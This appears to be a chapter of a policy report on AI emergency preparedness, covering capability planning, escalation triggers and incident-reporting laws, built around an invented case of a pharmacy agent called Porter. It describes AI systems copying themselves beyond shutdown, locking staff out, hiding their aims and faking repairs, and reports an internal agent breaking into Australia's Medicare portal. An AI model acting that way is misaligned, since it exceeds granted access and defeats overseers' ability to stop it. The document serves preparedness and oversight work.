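| A virus designed with AI escapes from a laboratory | 2 | A1 D1 N1 E2 X1 | A0 |
| An agent's faulty commands black out a region | 1 | A1 D1 N0 E2 X1 | A1 D0 N0 E2 X2 |

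Containing compute can't stop a virus that has already escaped, so the other ratings in that cell stay blank. In the blackout, engineers could disconnect the agent by hand, so neither capability is essential. In the second scenario, stopping the model would require shutting down so much computing that the damage would last for years, so X = 3.

| Rule | Mobilise institutions | Contain compute |
|---|---|---|
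| No-regret | 4 | 2 |
| Insurance (S ≥ 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Insurance, existential scenarios only (S = 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Decisive only (E = 3 and X ≤ 2) | 0 | 1 |

Mobilising institutions ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps a little in every scenario and harms nobody. Containing compute ranks first if the government counts only actions that could stop the crisis. The second scenario counts towards containment under the insurance rule but not under the no-regret rule, because the insurance formula has no limit on externalities. Leaving out that limit makes sense if the alternative is extinction, but less sense for a catastrophe most people would survive.

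Neither formula includes D, which is a weakness if officials use the totals to decide what to pay for. In this example, a government could improvise the mobilisation in three of the four scenarios but could not improvise the containment in any of them. Mobilisation therefore needs less preparation, even though it has the higher no-regret score.

### What the pilot found

The researchers rated each of the pilot's 13 capabilities at most twice. Rating all 65 capabilities once would mean filling 65 × 28 = 1,820 cells. The results are best read as hypotheses for a larger panel of experts to test.

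Mengesha and colleagues found that institutional mobilisation and international joint action led the ranking under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, containing a deployed model came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while institutional mobilisation qualified in just 4%. They think a government could start on coordination before it has settled how much risk to accept, and coordination is also cheap.

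That advice is sensible, but the agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. Every rule except the decisive-only one requires a capability to be at least partly effective, so some of the agreement is built in. The rating conventions also favour coordination, because raters judge each capability on the assumption that the ones it hands over to are already in place. But on Friday morning, a meeting of every relevant official would achieve little if none of them could get the servers stopped.

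The pilot's results for loss of control support the same conclusion. Some of those scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If that is right, a government with half the capabilities may be hardly better prepared for them than one with none. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was also widest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biology and 36% for cyber.

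The team found that existential scenarios added only the containment of compute, models, deployments and infrastructure to the capabilities already needed for global catastrophes. However, only seven scenarios counted as existential, and adding another rater might change this result.

The ratings also assume a generic competent government, but countries differ a great deal, so officials need a separate audit to find out what a particular country can do. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability to AI risks, its capacity to cope and its capacity to adapt. Combining the ratings with these indicators would show a government which of the capabilities it needs are missing.

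### How the United States and Britain list their capabilities

The United States has used capability-based planning at full scale. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House's Homeland Security Council wrote 15 planning scenarios. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed the tasks each would require, over 1,600 in total, and identified about 300 as critical. It then grouped these into 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue or mass vaccination. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes the process.

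DHS's *Target Capabilities List* (2007) set performance measures for 37 capabilities. For example, officials should notify people of an order to shelter indoors within 15 minutes and, when there is advance warning, complete an evacuation within 72 hours. The AI matrix has no such measures yet. "Contain compute" would be far more useful if it read "stop identified servers at any of the five largest providers within one hour of an order", because an exercise could show whether the government can do it.

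Twelve of the 15 scenarios were terrorist attacks, and the others were an earthquake, a hurricane and pandemic influenza. GAO reports that the council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because it considered the response to them already well developed. State and local officials doubted that the scenarios were a sound basis for planning and complained that federal grants focused too much on terrorism. According to Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005), DHS did not agree to change its focus until that year.

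Mengesha and colleagues warn that the American scenarios kept shaping the list of capabilities long after the threats had changed, and they recommend updating an AI scenario library whenever events pass agreed signposts. The government eventually replaced the list. The *Crosswalk of Target Capabilities to Core Capabilities* assigns each of the 37 old capabilities to one of the new capabilities in the National Preparedness Goal, so content based on the old scenarios carried over into the new list.

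Britain's equivalent is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how ready the government is for the reasonable worst-case scenarios in its planning assumptions. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), it was the first in which a dedicated team challenged the findings (red-teaming). The government says it is acting on "systemic findings" but hasn't published them, so outsiders can't tell how any capability scored.

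For AI, the usefulness of the assessment depends on the scenarios it includes. Because the UK register treats AI as a chronic risk, officials are likely to test their readiness for the Porter case only where it resembles a listed emergency, such as the new digital entry, and to overlook the running copies. Fixing this would take fairly little work, because the assessment already exists and needs only some AI scenarios. A natural time to add them would be from 2027, when the Cabinet Office plans to start applying the lessons of its review of the risk method.

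### Using the government's own AI futures

One source of scenarios is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), which describes five possible worlds built from six uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, how widely people adopt it, its effect on jobs, and international cooperation. To write the original set in 2023, the office took two extremes of each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Its analysts discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted on the remaining 13 to choose the five most diverse and informative.

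These worlds describe only background conditions, so a planner has to add an emergency to each. Running the Porter case through four of them shows which capabilities still work.

| World in 2030 | What changes in the Porter case | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn: progress slows and agents get limited access | Porter can suggest orders but seldom place them | Staff catch most errors, and ordinary management may cope |
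| Open Frontier: freely downloadable models nearly match the best closed ones | Porter runs on an open-weight model | Larkfield can't withdraw the model, so containing compute matters more |
| Augmented Growth: AI is mostly secure, but many workers can't do their jobs without it | Fewer pharmacists can manage stock by hand | Manual fallback needs regular practice |
| Take-Off: the leading AI hides its aims and controls critical systems | Porter conceals its copies, and repairs only seem to work | Officials need evidence that doesn't come from the AI or its logs |

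The details of the Porter case are invented, but its conditions come from the office's descriptions. The ability to get a model withdrawn looks essential today but is of little use in Open Frontier. Manual fallback is useful in all four worlds and may be the cheapest item on the list.

The office assumes the UK government makes no policy interventions, so that departments can test their own policies against each world. It also declines to estimate how likely each world is. Mengesha and colleagues checked their library against the five worlds and found that every scenario could occur in at least two. They infer that the government can't dismiss the resulting needs as far-fetched. This inference is limited because few of the scenarios fit Slow Burn. Someone who thought that world was by far the most likely would have good reason to spend less.

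### Whether likelihood is only hidden

A sceptic could reply that planners who refuse to estimate likelihoods still do so implicitly when they choose scenarios. Suppose the small matrix above included a third capability, rapid vaccine production, that helps only with the escaped virus. Under the no-regret rule, it scores 1 and containing compute scores 2. If the team then adds two more virus scenarios to the library, vaccine production scores 3 out of 6 and containment still scores 2, so the order reverses even though nobody has learned anything new about viruses or servers. Counting scenarios equally gives each one a weight of 1/n in a library of n, so the extra scenarios raise the total weight of viruses from a quarter to a half.

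Mengesha and colleagues concede that without explicit weights, the composition of the library determines how much weight each kind of scenario gets. They argue that fixed axes at least make the choice visible, and that explicit weights would again require the predictions they distrust. But even with fixed axes, the earlier steps depend on judgement. The team chose the four classes, and it tilted the library towards extreme events by preferring the more severe scenario for each combination.

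The objection affects some results more than others. In the matrix, mobilising institutions passes the no-regret test in every scenario where containing compute does, so no set of likelihoods could rank containment higher under that rule. Weights matter only when two capabilities help in different scenarios, as vaccines and containment do. Even then, officials don't need exact probabilities. With the original four scenarios, vaccines should rank above containment only if the virus is more likely than the Porter case and the blackout combined. Experts may agree on that comparison even if they can't agree on any of the three probabilities. A team that publishes a ranking should therefore also publish how much the weights would have to change to alter it.

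Although 12 of the 15 American scenarios concerned terrorism, GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities also applied to natural and accidental disasters. The bias showed mainly in prevention, where every capability was about terrorism. The scenarios' focus on terrorism therefore had a limited effect on the list of response capabilities, probably because injured people need similar help whatever hurt them. An unbalanced set of scenarios may matter more for AI, since stopping a model that copies itself has little in common with treating the people it has harmed.

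Likelihood mattered again when the money had to be divided. GAO complained that, because the council had chosen its scenarios without regard to probability, it wasn't clear how DHS would set priorities among the gaps. Two years later, DHS advised local authorities to consider how likely a chemical release was in their area before deciding whether to build their own decontamination unit or arrange access to someone else's. Planners for AI emergencies would also do well to leave likelihood until they decide what to fund. A list of cloud providers' emergency phone numbers is worth having even if it is unlikely to be needed. A team of engineers on duty day and night costs far more, so officials will have to estimate how often they would need one before paying for it.

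## Setting the triggers that turn an incident into an emergency

An escalation trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that moves an incident to a higher level of response. A good trigger means the people on duty don't have to argue about whether an incident is bad enough to escalate. It needs a fact that somebody can observe at the time, a threshold that two people would apply in the same way, and an action that follows. Stock markets have triggers like this. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball et al., 2026) describes how one large sell order in 2010 set off a chain reaction among trading algorithms that briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars of market value within fifteen minutes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move beyond a set limit.

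AI incidents rarely have a measure as clear as a share price, so planners have to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold.

### False alarms and lost hours

A trigger set too low produces false alarms, which disrupt services and lead people to ignore later alarms. Suppose a safety institute receives 1,000 incident reports a year, five of which mark the start of a real emergency. A trigger that catches 95% of real emergencies and wrongly fires on 5% of the other reports would produce about five true alarms and 50 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in ten would be true, even though the trigger sounds accurate.

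A trigger set too high delays the response. OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account over violent activity but didn't alert the Canadian police, because the case fell short of its internal threshold for credible, imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. If most people who write violent messages never hurt anyone, then with a lower threshold OpenAI would also have given the police the names of many harmless people, so the right threshold was harder to identify beforehand than it seems in hindsight.

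The best threshold depends on what the alarm sets in motion. If a false alarm costs F and a prompt response to a real emergency saves L, it is worth acting when the probability p that the emergency is real satisfies

p > F ÷ (F + L)

Suppose a prompt response to a real emergency would save £50 million. If a false alarm would cost £5,000 because ten officials lose a night's sleep, they should be called once the probability of a real emergency reaches 0.01%. If a false alarm would cost £50 million because it means switching off a model that ambulance dispatchers need, the model should be switched off only when that probability is above 50%. A protocol therefore needs several triggers for the same incident, with higher thresholds for steps that would cost more in a false alarm.

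### Eight questions and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide when an incident needs international coordination. It has three outcomes. "Escalate" mobilises an international response, "alert" shares information or offers help, and "discard" ends the international process, though a national one may continue. Officials work through eight questions in order:

1. **Was AI a causal factor?** Officials also record how confident they are. They discard the incident if they are fairly sure AI played no part, and keep an unclear case open while somebody investigates.
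2. **Is the system in scope?** Some laws exclude military or national security systems. The framework's written rules exclude nothing.
3. **Does the incident call for immediate escalation?** It does if an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if somebody has stolen a dangerous model's weights and nobody has confirmed containment, or if the developer can't confirm that it is able to intervene in, correct or shut down the system.
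4. **Is it part of a pattern?** Officials add up the harm from incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set period. The period is about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of victims, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **How severe is the harm?** Officials first check that it belongs to a recognised category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy. They escalate if any category reaches level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale from MIT, which differs from the UK register's impact score.
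6. **Is it spreading across borders?** Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation. So does harm still spreading across a border, if containing it requires action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Other harm that is spreading across a border leads to an alert.
7. **Does irreversible harm in one country affect others?** An example is permanent damage to financial data that other countries' markets rely on. This means escalation even if the incident itself is over.
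8. **Was it a serious near miss?** Officials issue an alert if the averted harm would have reached level 4 or 5 and the same failure could plausibly occur in another developer's systems or another country. They discard everything else.

Because the third question comes before any count of the harm, nobody has to wait for casualty figures when a developer has lost control of a model. The later questions identify incidents that no single severity score would. A national protocol could use the same sequence if it replaced the questions about borders with questions about whether the harm has spread beyond what one organisation or ministry can handle.

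To judge how irreversible the harm is, officials estimate D, the share of what existed before the incident that nobody can restore. D runs from 0 (everything can be restored) to 1 (nothing can). They estimate it separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the technology and society as well. Because officials rarely know D at the start, they use the highest value consistent with the first reports. In the Porter case, D for a hospital's records would be close to 0 if a backup exists and close to 1 if Porter deleted the only copy, so officials would assume there is no backup until somebody has checked.

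Gomez and colleagues base this rule on work by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who showed in 1974 that under uncertainty, keeping the option to act differently later is valuable. Officials can stand down if they start at too high an alert level, but they can't recover the hours lost by starting too low. However, people can imagine permanent damage from almost any incident. Without a firm limit on what counts as consistent with the evidence, the rule will cause many of the false alarms that a protocol should avoid.

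### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the framework to ten incidents, nine of them from the AI Incident Database, and to variations on them. Five of the ten incidents led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude Code | Escalate | Severity 4, from attacks on infrastructure in several countries |
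| Sexualised images of real people made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 countries |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss; researchers found the flaw and Moltbook fixed it within hours |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | Irreversible harm, including deaths, spreading across borders |
| Coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Near miss; similar agents could do worse |
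| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed use of AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Canadian shooting | Discard | AI might have detected the danger but wasn't a known cause |
| Russian military intelligence's influence campaign | Escalate | Combined severity of 4–5 |
| Russian-linked poisoning of AI training data | Escalate | Severity 4–5 |

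The framework worked best for distinct events in which AI's role was clear. The discarded cases are more troubling, because two of the decisions don't follow from the written rules. The team discarded the military case, potentially the most severe of the ten, because it was military, although the framework excludes no domains. It also discarded the ricin plot when nobody knew whether AI had played a part, although unclear cases should stay open under the first question. If investigators had confirmed that AI helped to make the ricin, the case would have gone straight to escalation. The team suggests a "refer out" option for military cases and asks whether suspected weapons cases need a "hold for investigation" status. Both seem worth adding, because a duty officer who can only continue or discard cases may discard too many.

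The severity scale also gave inconsistent results. The combined harm from the Grok images is rated 3 in the results table but 4–5 in the discussion. The scale works best for deaths, financial losses and other countable harms. It has no good measure of humiliation or emotional dependence, and gives no extra weight to harm to children. Despite these flaws, the Grok case led to escalation because later questions took its spread across borders into account.

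This test can't show how often the framework would raise a false alarm, because the team chose the incidents partly for their difficulty, judged them in hindsight and had no agreed correct answers to check their judgments against. The team leaves trials with officials and developers to future research.

Gomez and colleagues use the test and a comparison with existing laws to identify three design faults: waiting for confirmed harm, judging incidents one at a time, and setting thresholds that nobody can test under time pressure. Their findings also include a fourth, treating continuing harm as an event. All four affect the laws that determine which incidents governments hear about.

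### What developers must report by law

A legal duty to report incidents is the closest thing many developers have to an official emergency trigger, although having to report an incident doesn't make it an emergency. The EU and California define reportable incidents quite differently.

| | EU AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk, if the developer has signed | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
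| Reportable harm | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Serious incidents, with harm to mental health named explicitly | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with model weights; harm from a "catastrophic risk" |
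| Link to the AI | Direct or indirect | Reasonably likely, or merely suspected if someone has died | The incident must cause the harm; for catastrophic risks, the model must contribute materially |
| Reportable without physical or financial harm | Breach of rights obligations | No separate duty to report near misses | Deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |

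The AI Act's definition is broad but vague. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or loosely defined, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. A death in hospital is easy to recognise, but an engineer on a night shift can't tell whether a malfunction has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights".

The Act also covers fewer systems than its definition suggests. The European Union's *Article 73*, in force since 2 August 2026, requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the reporting duty probably applies to few systems until then. The amendment also narrows the term "safety component", which helps decide which systems are high-risk,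 and its preamble excludes systems meant solely for automation or efficient service. An agent that orders hospital stock seems to fit that exclusion, even if patients die when it fails.

Larkfield's underlying model may fall under a separate reporting duty. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents doesn't deal with reports about general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Code of Practice covers instead. According to Gomez and colleagues, the Code's signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but the Code is voluntary and mentions near misses only as part of other duties.

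*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is more exact. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law doesn't define "loss of control", which is a separate ground for a report.

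SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The definition for whistleblowers includes stolen weights that lead only to property damage, while the one for developers' reports covers stolen weights only if they lead to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues quote the broader version in places, but a developer deciding whether to file a report should use the narrower one. If thieves used a stolen model to empty bank accounts without physically injuring anyone, the theft wouldn't meet the narrower definition's weights provision, though losses above $1 billion could qualify as harm from a catastrophic risk.

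The words "single incident" are another limit. A chatbot that harmed one person in each of 60 unrelated conversations might never reach the threshold of 50, because a lawyer could argue that these were 60 separate incidents.

### Thresholds that people can measure

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms, shows what a testable threshold looks like. As Gomez and colleagues summarise the detailed rules, a failure is "major" if it affects a critical service and crosses thresholds on several measures:

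- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- more than 24 hours of disruption
- two or more EU countries affected
- a financial impact above €100,000

A bank can check most of these from its own records within hours, without needing a medical or legal opinion. DORA also requires firms to combine failures that share a root cause and occur within a rolling six-month period, so a firm can't avoid reporting a recurring fault by counting each failure separately.

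DORA's thresholds would need changing to suit an AI emergency. A loss of €100,000 may justify a report to a financial regulator but hardly a meeting of ministers. The thresholds also measure disruption better than harm to people. A faulty dosing system could kill five patients at one hospital without coming near the threshold of 100,000 clients. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the legal categories but agreeing on measurable proxies for them beforehand. For "serious harm to health" in the Porter case, a proxy might be "the same agent has cancelled orders for essential medicines at five or more unrelated hospitals within 12 hours". Larkfield could have counted those cancellations from its own logs on Thursday night, before any patient was harmed.

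DORA's six-month period for grouping incidents is also longer than the framework's 30 to 90 days. This matters because investigators connected some incidents in the Russian influence campaign only months or years later, and the framework has no way to reopen an expired period. A simple solution would be to keep the short periods for automatic grouping and let an investigator link older incidents when new evidence appears.

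### Triggers that need no confirmed harm

Most of the legal definitions apply only after someone has been harmed, so they make poor emergency triggers. For example, a developer can see that somebody has copied its model's weights but may never find out what they did with them. Gomez and colleagues argue that officials should escalate without confirmed harm when three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. These conditions justify the three grounds for immediate escalation in their framework.

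Public health has a precedent in the World Health Organization's reporting rules, which cover even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new human influenza. This works because a laboratory can identify smallpox. Judging whether a chatbot's answer amounts to "expert-level" help with a weapon is harder, so a protocol should name the specialists who will decide and include a way to reach them at night.

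Loss of control is easier to test if the criterion is what the developer can show. Under the framework, the criterion is whether the developer has *confirmed* that it can stop the system, so doubt counts in favour of escalation. This gives developers a reason to practise shutdowns, since a company that has never tested its controls can only say that they ought to work, while one that tested them last month can answer in minutes.

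This trigger relies on the developer's own answer. Governments can reduce that weakness by letting others activate the trigger too. A cloud provider that finds unauthorised copies of an agent, or a hospital whose agent keeps acting after staff have revoked its access, has direct evidence that normal controls have failed.

### Tolerances for harm that never stops

Some harm has no clear beginning. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found severe potential for disempowerment, such as a distorted sense of reality, in fewer than 1 in 1,000, and milder forms in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Under the framework's sixth question, such harm always counts as crossing borders and still spreading, so officials would have to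 either escalate it permanently or get used to it.

Banks have a similar problem with fraud, which happens every day. They compare losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses or their growth exceed an agreed tolerance. The Bank of England also requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues want the same approach for AI. Developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set tolerances with governments. Even the first step would take substantial work, because OpenAI counted users, Anthropic counted conversations, and the two companies looked for different things.

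OpenAI's figures imply around 700 million weekly users, so an increase from 0.07% to 0.08% would mean about 70,000 more people a week showing these signs. A tolerance in percentage points can therefore look strict and still permit a lot of harm, so it should also be given as a number of people.

A trigger based on weekly change can also miss slow growth. If it allows the rate to rise by up to 10% a week, a steady weekly rise of 3% never sets it off, even though the rate doubles in about 24 weeks. Anthropic's study found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Because a limit based only on the previous week's rate rises along with the harm, a protocol should also compare the rate with a fixed starting point and set an absolute ceiling.

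### The Porter case at hour 6, day 2 and day 10

The timeline starts at 7 a.m. on Friday. At hour 6 (1 p.m.), the lockout of hospital and payment systems has begun, Porter's copies are still running, and there are no known deaths or injuries. On day 2, Saturday, doctors attribute 12 deaths and 30 serious injuries to the lockout. By day 10, services are back and the death toll has reached 60.

The table shows when each rule first fires. It compares the wording of the rules and leaves aside whether each law would bind Larkfield.

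| Rule | First fires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spread that requires action abroad | Hour 6 | Copies are running on an American provider's servers |
| Developer can't confirm control | Hour 6, on a cautious reading | Suspending the accounts didn't stop Porter |
| Thresholds like DORA's | Hour 6 | More than 100,000 bank customers can't make payments; the 24-hour threshold follows on day 2 |
| Forecast impact score of 4 | Hour 6 | The worst plausible outcome includes days without hospital systems |
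| EU AI Act's definition | Day 2 | First confirmed deaths |
| SB 53, loss of control causing death | Day 2 | First confirmed deaths, if this counts as loss of control |
| UK impact score of 3 from deaths alone | Day 10 | 60 deaths, above the minimum of 41 |
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | Day 10 | 60 deaths, above the threshold of 50 |

The rules that don't require confirmed harm can take effect most of a day before the incident meets the first legal definition. In that time, officials could move insulin between hospitals and the cloud provider could look for the copies. Legal reporting deadlines would probably add further delay, since California allows 15 days for most reports.

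The AI Act's infrastructure category might never apply, because the disruption must be "serious and irreversible". A literal reading would exclude a nationwide hospital failure that engineers repaired after three days, as long as nobody died.

The wording on loss of control also causes trouble. Larkfield can stop Porter by switching off its model for everyone, so its lawyers could say that it never lost control. In the test of the framework, the team similarly decided against immediate escalation for the coding agent because the developer could still intervene. But Larkfield can't switch off its model without cutting off ambulance dispatchers. A better trigger would be that the developer can't stop the system *without causing serious harm elsewhere*, which is clearly the case on Friday.

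### The impact score as one trigger among several

A trigger that relied on a UK impact score based on confirmed deaths would be met only on day 10, so it should use the duty officer's forecast instead. A protocol might call for action when the worst plausible outcome within 24 hours scores at least 4, or when the harm so far scores at least 3.

A forecast depends on judgement, which is a good reason to combine it with other triggers. For example, four triggers might each catch 80% of real emergencies and fire wrongly on 5% of other incidents. If their errors are independent, the rule for combining them has a large effect.

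| Rule | Real emergencies caught | Other incidents that set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | 99.8% | 18.5% |
| Any two of the four | 97.3% | 1.4% |

Requiring two triggers to declare an emergency removes most false alarms and misses few real emergencies. A single trigger could still prompt an alert, which causes little disruption. The grounds for immediate escalation should remain an exception to the two-trigger rule, because waiting for a second sign that somebody has stolen a dangerous model could use up the only hours in which anyone can act.

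In practice, the errors won't be independent. At seven on Friday, a forecast score of 4 and the spread to American servers would satisfy the two-trigger rule, but both rely on Larkfield's account of the copies, so both are wrong if Larkfield is mistaken. Two triggers are much stronger evidence when different organisations report them, for example when hospitals report an insulin shortage and a cloud provider reports servers that nobody at Larkfield rented.

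## Notifying the government and sharing information during an incident

A trigger is useful only if the people who notice it tell someone who can act, and in AI incidents the people who notice often work for the developer. In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the government didn't hear about it until September.

### The Medicare portal breach

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

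Early on Friday 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was running internally was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After trying and failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent broke into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia four weeks later, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after that.

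| Stage of the delay | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

OpenAI sent the email to an address for public tip-offs. In it, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. It also offered a briefing.

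Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon. Staff began validating the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday.

The choice of channel probably caused a delay. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites people to report weaknesses in its systems so that the agency can investigate them. Checking reports once a day may be enough for a weakness that somebody has only spotted, but OpenAI's own agent had already exploited this one, which warranted a phone call to a duty officer.

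The government had made the breach public by 24 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor.

*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had good procedures for malicious cyber activity, but hadn't designed them to recognise a novel incident like this one. Because officials weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident, they didn't consider its wider implications early on.

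The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all on 10 November. One is to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents by set deadlines, including cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The government plans to legislate in 2027.

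A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay, because such deadlines usually run from when a company becomes aware of an incident. If OpenAI became aware on 12 August, a 24-hour rule would have produced a notice on 13 August, four weeks sooner but still 55 days after the breach. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who argues that compulsory reporting needs to come with monitoring of what agents do while they run. The dates support her argument, although her company has a commercial interest in security spending.

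### Who must report, and how fast

The table compares the main rules, including a British bill that Parliament hasn't yet passed. Zhang and colleagues summarise the European and American deadlines in a comparison with China, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes the British ones.

| Rule | Who tells whom | Deadline for the first report | Content | Status in December 2026 |
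|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk system tells the market regulator in the country of the incident | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious incidents | May be incomplete, with a full report to follow | In force, but probably covers few systems before December 2027 |
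| EU Code of Practice | A developer that has signed tells the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, model involved, response so far | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable public authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use of a model | In force since 1 January 2026 |
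| New York's RAISE Act | A large frontier developer tells the state authorities | 72 hours | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | A regulated organisation tells its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre | 24 hours, then a fuller report within 72 hours | At first the organisation, service and incident; later the nature, consequences and possible impact | Not yet law |

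The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code, which is voluntary, sets specific deadlines in days. A developer that hasn't signed the Code must show that it meets the reporting duty in some other way.

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this among ten gaps in the country's rules and warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee disclosure. Older laws cover some AI incidents. For example, companies must report most personal data breaches within 72 hours, and operators of essential services must report serious disruptions to their computer systems.

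The bill would extend these rules to more companies and to significant security incidents that haven't yet disrupted a service. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December. In October the AI minister promised amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, but Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry must follow. So even if the bill passes this month, developers won't know for some time exactly which AI incidents they must report.

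All these deadlines are too long for an emergency. If each rule applied to Larkfield and the deadline ran from 7 a.m. on Friday, California's 24 hours would end on Saturday, the day doctors attribute the first 12 deaths to the lockout. The Code's two days would end on Sunday and New York's 72 hours on Monday, when the lockout is almost over. A 15-day deadline would expire after all 60 patients had died.

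Another problem with the British bill is that it would not require providers to identify and inform affected customers until they had sent the full report to the regulator, which could be three days into the incident. Hospitals that let Porter manage their servers need a warning on Friday morning, before the lockout starts.

An emergency protocol needs its own deadline for notifying the government, such as a phone call within an hour of any escalation trigger. A separate liaison officer can make the call if developers worry about distracting engineers. Developers may also object that early calls spread mistakes, but a duty officer can correct a mistaken warning more easily than make up for a missing one.

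### What to say when facts are few

A first notice should help the recipient decide what to do in the next few hours, but it doesn't need to explain the incident fully. It should separate what the company has confirmed from what it suspects and what it doesn't know. Larkfield's first two notices might look like this.

| | First notice, 7.15 a.m. on Friday | Follow-up at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Porter is cancelling medicine orders at many hospitals, and suspending their accounts hasn't stopped it | Porter is also locking staff out of hospital and payment systems |
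| Suspected | Thursday's update is the cause | Engineers have reproduced the fault with the update |
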